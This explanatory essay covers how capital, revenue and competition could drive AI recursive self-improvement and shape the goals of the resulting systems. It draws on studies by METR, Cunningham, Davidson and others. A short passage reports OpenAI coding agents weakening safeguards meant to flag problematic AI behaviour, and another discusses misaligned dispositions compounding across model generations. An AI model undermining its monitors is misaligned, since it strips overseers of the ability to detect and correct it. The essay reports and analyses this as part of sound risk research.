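# Capital incentives, competition and the goals of self-improving AI

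## What does it mean to say that capital would drive recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next ones. The idea began as speculation in the 1950s. Companies have since begun to automate parts of their own AI research, using investors' money and competing with one another. This has led to an economic version of the idea, in which the pursuit of profit and the fear of losing to rivals would drive self-improvement regardless of what anyone plans, and would also determine the resulting systems' goals.

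### From the intelligence explosion to automated research

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that people could set a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He expected machines to take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought the outcome might be a utopia or the end of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

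Later writers quote the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

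Good's argument is only about ability, and it leaves out who would pay for the second machine, who would want it, and how long each round would take. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later recast the explosion in economic terms, as growth through "cognitive reinvestment". Intelligence goes back into producing more intelligence, much as a firm reinvests its profits, though what is reinvested is still thought rather than money.

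People now use the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) in at least three ways. Two economists at METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, have sorted these by how much each requires of the feedback loop. The loosest usage, which they find in Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among others, includes any case where models' abilities help improve models. For example, a coding assistant that saves a researcher an hour's work on the next model would qualify.

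A stricter usage requires feedback strong enough for super-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The strictest usage requires full autonomy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without people. Favaro and Clark add that AI has not reached this point and may never do so.

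The METR economists stopped using RSI as a technical term because of this confusion. They ask instead whether the feedback would be enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress that keeps speeding up even if human labour, chips and other outside inputs stop growing. This question is separate from autonomy. Progress could slow in a laboratory without people if each advance were harder to find than the last, and it could accelerate in one where staff only chose directions. A loop that speeds up only while investors keep buying more chips is RSI in the loose sense, but it isn't self-sustaining, because it stalls when they stop buying more.

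### Where the loop stood in late 2026

In the loose sense, RSI is already under way. According to Anthropic, by May 2026 its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its codebase. Claude agents also worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the gap between a floor and a ceiling of performance, compared with about 23% for two human researchers in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

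It is harder to establish how much this speeds up progress as a whole. The closest outside look is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The public measure behind this estimate is an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

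Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

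If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have multiplied researchers' labour by much more than two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) treats capability as roughly the product of training compute (computing power) and the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress; Cotra allows for 2 to 3. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so a gain of two to three times requires four to nine times the labour. Because easy ideas run out sooner at the higher pace, Cotra puts the multiple of labour now required at about ten.

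Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since Cotra's weights are assumptions and people tend to overestimate how much AI raises their own productivity. But the square root shows why a laboratory with cheap artificial labour still needs money for the chips that run its experiments.

*How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), however, found no clear change in the rate of progress on seven problems in algorithmic efficiency, including the training of a small language model and the chess program Stockfish. It did find a clear acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities and new mathematics. The study used public records, which may miss an acceleration inside the leading companies because they do not publish their best methods. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that AI was by then speeding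 up every kind of optimization equally.

OpenAI's own data show that automation is uneven within the company. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often its coding agents (AI systems that carry out software work on their own) finish research tasks without human help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the figures. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise over time cannot be attributed to greater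 ability alone. The company still describes humans as "central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

The loop exists and still includes people, and nobody outside the companies can yet tell whether it would keep accelerating on its own. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted that analysis as well.

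### How capital can drive the loop

Capital is money that investors and owners put into a company in the expectation of a return. The simplest way it could drive RSI is by paying for it. Revenue buys compute, compute makes better models, and better models bring in more revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this cycle a flywheel. Frontier companies are those that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. By Todd's figures, their combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold so far in 2026. Needing money in this sense doesn't imply greed, since a charity that wanted to build the same models would need the same chips.

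Capital can also supply the motive. A company might automate its research because its owners expect the automated laboratory to earn more than it costs. A hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes suggests how that calculation could come out at OpenAI. The median researcher there would have given up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to keep frontier coding agents. This measures how useful the agents are to researchers, but not what motivates the people who run the company, who may also want scientific prestige, national advantage or a safer outcome than they expect from others.

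Capital can also select which developers grow. Todd puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the combined revenue rises, the combined growth rate moves towards Anthropic's, even though neither company has changed its conduct. Any trait that helps a developer grow could become more common in the industry in the same way. If customers and investors favour the developers that automate research fastest, those developers will come to make up most of the industry, even if some of their founders never cared about money.

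Needing capital, seeking profit and facing competitive selection can occur separately. A laboratory funded by a rich and patient donor is free of the profit motive but can still become irrelevant if its rivals move faster. A profit-seeking monopolist faces hardly any selection. Evidence that RSI is expensive therefore does not show that profit motivates it, nor does a company's greed show that a more scrupulous one would lose.

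### Whose goals?

"Goals" also needs care, because people use the word for things that belong to companies, training procedures and trained models. The developer of a coding agent, for example, may want to sell a product that completes engineering work without supervision. Training cannot use this company aim directly. Instead, it pushes the model to raise a score, called the training signal, which might combine a program's speed with whether it passes a set of correctness checks. Anthropic uses such a measure to test each new model, and a developer could train on one.

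Training produces a model with dispositions, which are tendencies to act in certain ways, whether or not anyone intended them. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. OpenAI had put those safeguards in place, so it almost certainly did not want them weakened. One such incident does not prove a settled disposition, since that would require the behaviour to recur across different circumstances.

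A company may be unable to score models on what it wants, and settle for something easier to measure. Models with different dispositions can also earn the same score, just as a conscientious pupil and one who has seen the answers can get the same mark. A market might therefore shape company aims very strongly and still leave the dispositions of models largely to chance.

### The argument in steps

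With these distinctions in place, the case that capital would drive RSI and decide its direction runs as follows.

1. The improvement loop needs money, above all for compute.
2. Investors and companies put money where they expect returns.
3. Rivals overtake a developer that holds back.
4. Developers train their systems to do what pays.
5. Systems that help to build their successors carry those aims forward.

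Steering, in which developers or governments deliberately choose the goals that AI systems serve, therefore matters more as those systems take over more of their own improvement.

The first three premises are about pace, specifically whether the loop runs and whether anyone could slow it without unacceptable losses. The last two are about direction. Any of the five could be false while the others are true.

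The need for money might not last. If better algorithms alone could sustain the acceleration, a developer could continue with the chips it already had, and investors would lose much of their influence over it. Anthropic expects something closer to the opposite, with the pace under full RSI set by the availability of compute or the speed of finding efficiencies. The answer depends on how far better software can replace additional hardware, which is an empirical question.

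Expected returns might also draw capital away from self-improvement research. A developer can create enormous value and keep little of it, and Todd notes that fierce competition from open-source models tends to hold prices below what AI is worth to its users. An investor who foresees this may prefer that the developer sell its existing models rather than pay for research to replace them.

The evidence for the premise about rivalry comes partly from the companies themselves. Anthropic writes that the incentive to defect quietly from a joint pause would be "enormous", because whoever continued could inherit the lead, and that a pause by one laboratory would mostly change who is in front. It also says it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Similarly, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI described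 how AI was speeding up its research at the same time as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Companies have an interest in describing their haste as forced on them, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The premise would fail if developers found a way to verify one another's restraint, or if the leader were far enough ahead to wait.

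The premise could be true of what developers train their systems to do and still be harmless. Customers may pay for honest and dependable systems, and the market would then push developers in a direction most people welcome. The premise could also be false in a worrying way, because training on profitable tasks might produce dispositions that nobody would pay for.

The least certain step is whether models would pass their goals on to their successors. Favaro and Clark raise the possibility that present models' rare misalignment, where they depart from what developers intend, could compound as models build their successors. They also allow that well-aligned models might discover solutions that people have missed. A third possibility is that little accumulates, because people can set the goals afresh with each generation as long as they choose the problems and write the scoring rubrics.

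Even if every premise holds, the argument is useful in practice only when commercial pressure is strong enough to change the goals of AI systems but still leaves developers or governments some room to resist it. When Good advised giving machines the aim of serving human beings, he assumed that somebody would be free to choose that aim. If rivals punish every developer whose choice of goals costs it sales, developers are least able to choose goals when the choice matters most. Without that pressure, developers can choose freely, but then competition is not driving the process.

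## How does money feed the improvement loop?

The further a developer could get with better algorithms without buying more chips, the less self-improvement depends on capital. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of models to study this. The first contains no money, and later ones add shortages and then the revenue that might relieve them.

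### The core loop

The analysis starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, the model describes researchers working to raise algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that halves the compute doubles the efficiency. Earlier discoveries can speed up later ones by providing better tools, or slow them down by using up the easy ideas.

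Economists measure such effects with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Suppose efficiency rises by 1% while the number of researchers stays the same. If the rate of discovery then rises by more than 1%, growth speeds up by itself. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and if it rises by less, growth slows toward zero unless the number of researchers keeps increasing. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, this elasticity has been well below 1, which is why steady progress has taken ever more research effort.

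Past discoveries affect the pace of new ones directly, and AI adds a second route. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. The strength of this core feedback loop is the product of two elasticities: how much capability rises when algorithms improve, and how much discovery speeds up when capability rises. A low value for either one weakens the whole loop. Progress accelerates by itself if the loop's strength and the direct effect of past discoveries add up to more than one.

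In this model, training compute and the human workforce stay fixed, so a developer that passed the threshold could speed up without raising more money for expansion.

### What the loop can run short of

A loop that passes the threshold can fall back below it if some input fails to keep up. That input could be human labour, since AI agents may write code well but lack the judgement to pick worthwhile problems. It could also be data, or the compute needed for the final training of a model, for experiments that test new ideas, or for inference, which here means running the AI systems that do the research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments.

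The paper's appendix describes an extreme case of dependence on training compute, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. Better algorithms then raise capability only until efficiency matches compute. After that, further improvements to algorithms have no effect until someone buys more chips.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that past algorithmic progress depended on scale. Methods for the initial training stage improved about 1.5-fold a year in small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. This difference may reflect researchers' incentives rather than a limit of the algorithms themselves. Researchers who expected more chips every year had every reason to look for methods that suit large models. Under a lasting shortage, they would look for methods that suit small ones, as academic laboratories already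 do, and an AI system that had to improve itself on fixed hardware could do the same. If the difference is instead inherent to the algorithms, self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips would soon bring disappointing gains.

### Adding the money

The economic feedback loop is a more general version of the flywheel of revenue and compute, with output replacing revenue. Wider use of AI also generates training data.

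"Output" can mean gross domestic product (GDP), and then the loop works only once AI raises production across the economy. It can also mean the revenue of a single AI company. The loop then needs only that company's customers, and the company can buy more chips without much affecting their price. Cunningham and colleagues consider these company-level effects "self-evidently already occurring". They also suggest a looser reading in which output is the company's budget, whether the money comes from customers or investors.

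With money in the model, progress accelerates by itself when three channels add up to more than one:

- **Core loop:** *d* × *c* ÷ (1 − *s*). Here *d* is how strongly discovery responds to capability, *c* is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms, and *s* is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. The faster ideas get harder to find, the larger 1 − *s* becomes and the weaker the loop.
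- **Money spent on training:** *y* × (*t* + *u*). Here *y* is how strongly output responds to capability, while *t* and *u* are how strongly capability responds to training compute and to data.
- **Money spent on research:** *y* × *c* × *e* ÷ (1 − *s*). Here *e* is how strongly discovery responds to compute for experiments and for running AI researchers.

If capability has no effect on output, *y* is zero and only the core loop is left.

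The second channel works through revenue rather than algorithms. A company that sells a model, buys chips with the proceeds and trains a better model could in principle accelerate its progress without automating any research. "Self-sustaining" therefore has a broader meaning here than in the core loop, since it includes chips bought with AI's own earnings.

The formula also assumes that 1% more output adds 1% to the rate at which chips and data accumulate. This is plausible for one company among many buyers, but less so for a whole industry, whose members bid against one another for the products of the same factories. Companies can also face obstacles other than price. In the United States, opposition from local residents ended at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

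### A worked example

Cunningham and colleagues estimate only the core loop, which they rewrite as a product of three numbers.

The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so the return is 1.

The second is the increase in research productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude's score had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the first estimates of its effect on engineers were close to zero. A productivity gain of 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, is about a fourfold increase.

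The third is the response of capability to algorithms, about 6.5. At that value, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds roughly 4.5 points to the index.

Multiplying the three numbers gives 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59, well short of one. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, with the other two numbers fixed, each point of capability would have to raise research productivity by 15% rather than 9% for the product to reach one. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

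If the core loop supplies 0.59, the two economic channels would have to supply about 0.41 for the total to reach 1. This only illustrates the scale, because Cunningham and colleagues give no numbers for those channels. If all the extra money went into training compute, and capability responded to compute as strongly as to algorithms, each point of capability would have to bring in about 6% more money. If the money also paid for research, and compute made up two-thirds of research costs, about 4% would be enough.

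AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If revenue triples while the index rises by 16 points, each point corresponds to about 7% more revenue. That appears to be enough, but the rise in the index may not have caused all of that growth. Revenue also grows when businesses learn to use models they already have, and part of any one company's growth comes from taking sales from rivals. If every company's budget grows by 7%, higher chip prices also absorb some of the increase.

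The 0.59 is sensitive to the fourfold gain, which is self-reported and probably too high. Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the gain for research as a whole, because labour is only one of the inputs. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would lower the core loop to about 0.28. But a gain of roughly tenfold would have reached the threshold, and Anthropic's staff have since informally reported about twelvefold, though with newer models and so probably over more points.

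The return to research is just as uncertain. One estimate is that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold, which would double the return and raise the core loop to about 1.2. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would imply a lower return for the same progress. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was getting stronger but that acceleration was probably not yet self-sustaining. The conclusion about self-sustaining acceleration depends on inputs that could each be wrong by a factor of two.

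### When the whole economy is in the loop

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the whole economy instead of one developer. It treats the economy as an innovation network, in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better AI software can help engineers design better chips, which can then run more AI software. In a second, financial loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the two loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

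In one simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and within six years the model reaches a singularity, a point at which the quantities in the equations become infinite.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account by Davidson and colleagues, reports that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and that automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to research have diminished much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere.

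These low percentages depend on the model's assumption that enough output from automated tasks can always make up for slowness in the tasks that only people can do. In an economy with bottlenecks, the human tasks would limit total output, and each additional AI worker would add less than the one before. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but argue that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. However, the six-year simulation leaves the bottlenecks out. They add that an economy only just above the threshold might take many decades to reach the singularity.

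In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, objects to the singularity itself because equations of this type let each improvement feed back immediately. Each round of a real loop takes time, which he calls the generation time. If every round takes at least a month, capability can grow faster than any exponential, but it cannot become infinite by a fixed date, however much it gains in each round. A singularity requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero.

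Ord's argument is about software loops with fixed compute, but it applies even more strongly to loops that depend on money, since a round that includes building a data centre or a chip factory cannot shrink to hours. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literal infinities, and takes them as a sign that the model must stop fitting before then. If so, the six-year result is a poor guide to dates, but it does show that modest automation outside software could matter a great deal.

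### Revenue or expectations

Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 made a frontier developer's accounts public. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, 14 times as much as a year earlier. At the end of 2025, the company was earning less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing infrastructure. In the second quarter of 2026, it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute. Revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion, according to *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (EconoTimes, 2026). This implies about $17 billion in the third quarter.

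The company's headline losses are less informative than they look. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports a loss of $42 billion for 2025, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge. The loss for the first half of 2026 was $80 billion, most of it from a change in the estimated value of notes that can convert into shares. That change used no cash, and the company's operations brought in $3.9 billion over those six months.

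Customers were therefore covering the current compute bill, which is the economic loop in its simplest form, but not future bills. Tully counts seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion in total, about 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. That portion equals more than six years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Other reports put the total at $518 billion in September and $900.9 billion in November. The three figures may not count the same things, but all of them far exceed what the company earns.

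Investors have filled the gap. Anthropic raised about $91.6 billion from its public offering and another $26 billion from a simultaneous private sale of shares (Anthropic, 2026), together about 30 times the cash its operations generated in the first half of the year. The market valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day of trading (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026), or about 26 times its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. Few people would pay that for the existing business alone. Cunningham and colleagues likewise conclude that expectations, rather than current revenue, finance most of developers' budgets across the industry.

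Investors' expectations speed up the loop because a developer can raise money on a striking new model before the model has earned anything. Budgets may therefore respond to gains in capability more strongly than revenue does. Expectations also make the loop easier to break, because investors may stop funding a developer if they come to expect fewer future customers, even if its current customers stay. The Anthropic sale went ahead amid fears of an AI bubble.

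Some of the investors also have mixed motives. The buyers in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC, all of which supply chips or cloud computing. A supplier can gain from Anthropic's spending even if the shares do badly, so its investment is weaker evidence that AI itself will be profitable than a pension fund's would be. It also makes part of the industry's funding depend on the same boom in chip sales that the funding supports.

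### The case for needing little new money

The opposing case is that most of the improvement could come from software. Once AI systems can replace human AI researchers, each gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more of these systems, which then find further gains. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60% chance that an explosion of this kind would compress more than three years of AI progress at the current pace into one year. How far it went would depend on the initial speed-up, how quickly returns to software research diminished, and how close algorithms already were to the limits of efficiency.

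Researchers who take this possibility seriously still think money would help. Forethought, the research group where Tom Davidson works, has published rough odds that each of several loops could sustain acceleration on its own once AI does the research. It gives about 50% for software, about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips. These odds are judgements, but they rise with the amount of physical investment a loop requires, so software, which could most easily do without investors, has the lowest odds.

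The main dispute is whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of the compute that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this as a single number, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour. If it is above one, the two are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. If it is below one, they are complements, and extra researchers wait for the same machines.

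What an explosion requires depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, all of a growing AI workforce contributes to research, and its contribution has to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Whitfill and Wu think this is possible on the existing evidence. If they are complements, expanding the workforce soon stops helping, so algorithms would have to improve explosively even with a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

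The estimate uses 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies respond by using much more compute per employee, compute and employees look like substitutes. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, well within the range where a software-only explosion is possible.

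Testing an idea at close to full size costs more as models grow, so Whitfill and Wu then replaced the amount of research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

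So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, and the data are too weak to show which is right. Few companies publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu set it at one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. That ratio is hard to reconcile with the later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments. An error in the ratio would barely affect the estimates if the true ratio were constant across companies and years, but nobody knows whether it was.

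The problem is worse for the second estimate. Fixing the ratio amounts to assuming that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed, but that number is the input whose effect the estimate is meant to measure. Once the regression also controls for training compute, prices can explain only variation in headcount. Both results are therefore poor evidence about whether compute is a hard limit, though the one near zero suggests it is and 2.58 suggests it isn't.

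Developers could produce better evidence by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress, as Cunningham and colleagues propose. A cheaper option would be to ask managers what they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Such data would also be valuable because few people work on these questions. Basil Halperin co-wrote both economic models, Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the first, and Anton Korinek, who co-wrote the second, now works at the Anthropic Institute, though the research was done before he joined.

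### If the funding stopped

The estimates so far give a rough idea of what a halt in investment would do. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. If capability responds equally to both, they add roughly 17 points a year to the index, about ten from compute and seven from algorithms. Freezing the stock of training chips would immediately end the yearly ten-point gain from compute.

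The strength of the core loop would determine what happened to the other seven. At a strength of 0.59, and with no growth in staff or in compute for experiments, algorithmic progress would slow each year. Investors would then have something close to a brake on the whole process. At a strength above one, progress would slow when new chips stopped arriving, then speed up again on the chips already installed. A developer in that position could do without new investors, although its existing owners would keep whatever legal control they had.

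Even in the first case, the brake would act slowly. People who bought Anthropic's new shares cannot ask for their money back. They can sell the shares to somebody else, which lowers the share price and makes the next round of funding more expensive, but the company keeps the cash. Tully expected its reserves to exceed $200 billion after the sale. The contracts would also slow the brake, since they entitle Anthropic to large amounts of compute for as long as it can pay.

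A loss of customers would put pressure on the company sooner. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes fixed sums for its capacity while its customers can leave at any time. Besides trying harder to sell, Anthropic could use the idle capacity for experiments, since it would be paying for that capacity either way. While the reserves lasted, losing customers could leave the company with more compute for improving its own models.

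If only one company lost its funding, it would fall behind rivals that kept buying chips, even if its own software improvement loop could continue. If every developer lost funding, no rival would pull ahead by buying more chips, and the pace of improvement would depend on how well reasoning can replace experiments. Investors therefore have the most leverage over a developer while it still needs their next investment to keep up with rivals.

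## Would a profit-seeking company choose self-improvement?

An investor would want to know what self-improvement could earn before paying for it. The economist Robin Hanson asked blog readers this question in November 2008, in "Fund UberTool?", the post that opens *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

UberTool Corp is an imaginary company whose tools can each help improve the others. It plans to spend millions of dollars on repeated rounds of mutual improvement. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements for its own toolmakers until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson accepts that even a tiny chance of success on that scale might justify the investment, but asks what could persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

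The expected return is the chance of success multiplied by the value of the prize and by the share the company would keep. For example, a 1% chance at $10 trillion is worth $100 billion to a company that would keep all of it, but only $5 billion to one that would keep a twentieth. The investor also has to compare this return with what the same money could earn elsewhere.

Hanson mainly doubted that self-improvement would succeed. Sets of tools have often improved one another, but by Hanson's count at most three such bursts in human history have substantially changed world economic growth. Hanson's test case was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools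 had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson attributed this to an effective tool needing thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. A company that works in secret has less access to these insights.

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have pulled ahead of the world, but thought this was because of the kind of tool he was building. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, can make itself 50% faster by optimizing its own code, but only once, because the faster version is no better at finding further improvements. Engelbart's tools likewise saved people typing but did little of their thinking. His team also produced only a small part of the technology it relied on. If a company creates 1% of the progress it uses, making its staff 50% more productive speeds up that progress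 by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky thought the outcome would be different if the tool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the outside world's intellectual work.

By that standard, AI developers in 2026 have a better case than Engelbart had, since their tools do some of the research, but they still depend on other companies for chips and electricity. Yudkowsky also warned that an UberTool would look suspicious if it talked about discounted cash flows and return on investment, because people who believed in such a plan would not act like that.

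### The case for investing

A lead in self-improvement could compound. Suppose two developers start with equally efficient algorithms. One triples its efficiency each year, while the other automates more of its research and quadruples its efficiency. After two years, the second developer gets about 1.8 times as much from the same chips as the first. If its better models also speed up its research, the gap widens even faster. Hanson lists early wins that make later ones easier among the conditions that help one competitor dominate. Yudkowsky put most weight on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

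Automation could also make research cheaper. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that Meta offered signing bonuses of $100 million to lure leading researchers from rivals. But the savings on salaries would be limited. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute. Staff and everything else cost $2.9 billion, so even free labour would have saved less than 30%. Most of the return on automation would have to come from faster progress.

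Investors already accept large losses in the hope of later profits. In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. This spending shows that investors expect an enormous market, but not that they expect the money to come from self-improvement, because a company that only wanted to sell more capable office software might lose as much.

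### Who would keep the profit?

Self-improvement could succeed technically and still disappoint investors. Suppose several developers have similar chips and data, and their AI systems all search for the best way to use them. In time, the systems should find methods that perform about equally well. Customers would then have little reason to prefer one developer's model, so developers would cut prices to compete, until the price barely covered the cost of running the model. The developers may earn almost nothing from the technology itself, even if the world gains enormously from it.

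Leaks would shorten the time in which a leader could charge more. Researchers change employers, and rivals can use distillation, which is training a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally catch up with the frontier within months. If they also automate their research, they can close the same gap in ability in less time. A leader could then have a larger lead than before and still have only a few months to recover its costs.

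In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. This doesn't show that profit margins are vanishing, because the cost of running models is falling too. Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying to serve customers, was about 40% in 2025.

A developer can also spend most of its profit on keeping up with competitors. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* gives Anthropic's projected operating profit for the second quarter of 2026 as $559 million, roughly 5% of revenue. A developer can therefore charge well above the cost of running a model and still have little left after research and other expenses.

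The zero-profit argument also assumes that sellers have the capacity to serve each other's customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) estimated that global capacity to produce tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appeared to be growing about tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) found that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, although the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion that year. A developer whose data centres are full gains nothing by undercutting a rival, because it cannot serve the customers it would win. As long as the shortage lasts, prices can stay above cost even if every model is equally good.

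However, the extra profit may go to whoever owns the chips. According to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent more than 220,000 chips from SpaceX, whose xAI division is a direct competitor. That is up to about $5,700 per chip per month. Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft. These sums are not pure profit, because suppliers have to buy and power the machines, but they show how much a developer's success can enrich other companies.

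Developers also don't all have similar hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that Anthropic had significantly less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts Google DeepMind somewhere between 1 million and 2.5 million. Even with identical software, a developer with more chips could train larger models and run more experiments. But frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, and a rival with enough money could rent some of the rest.

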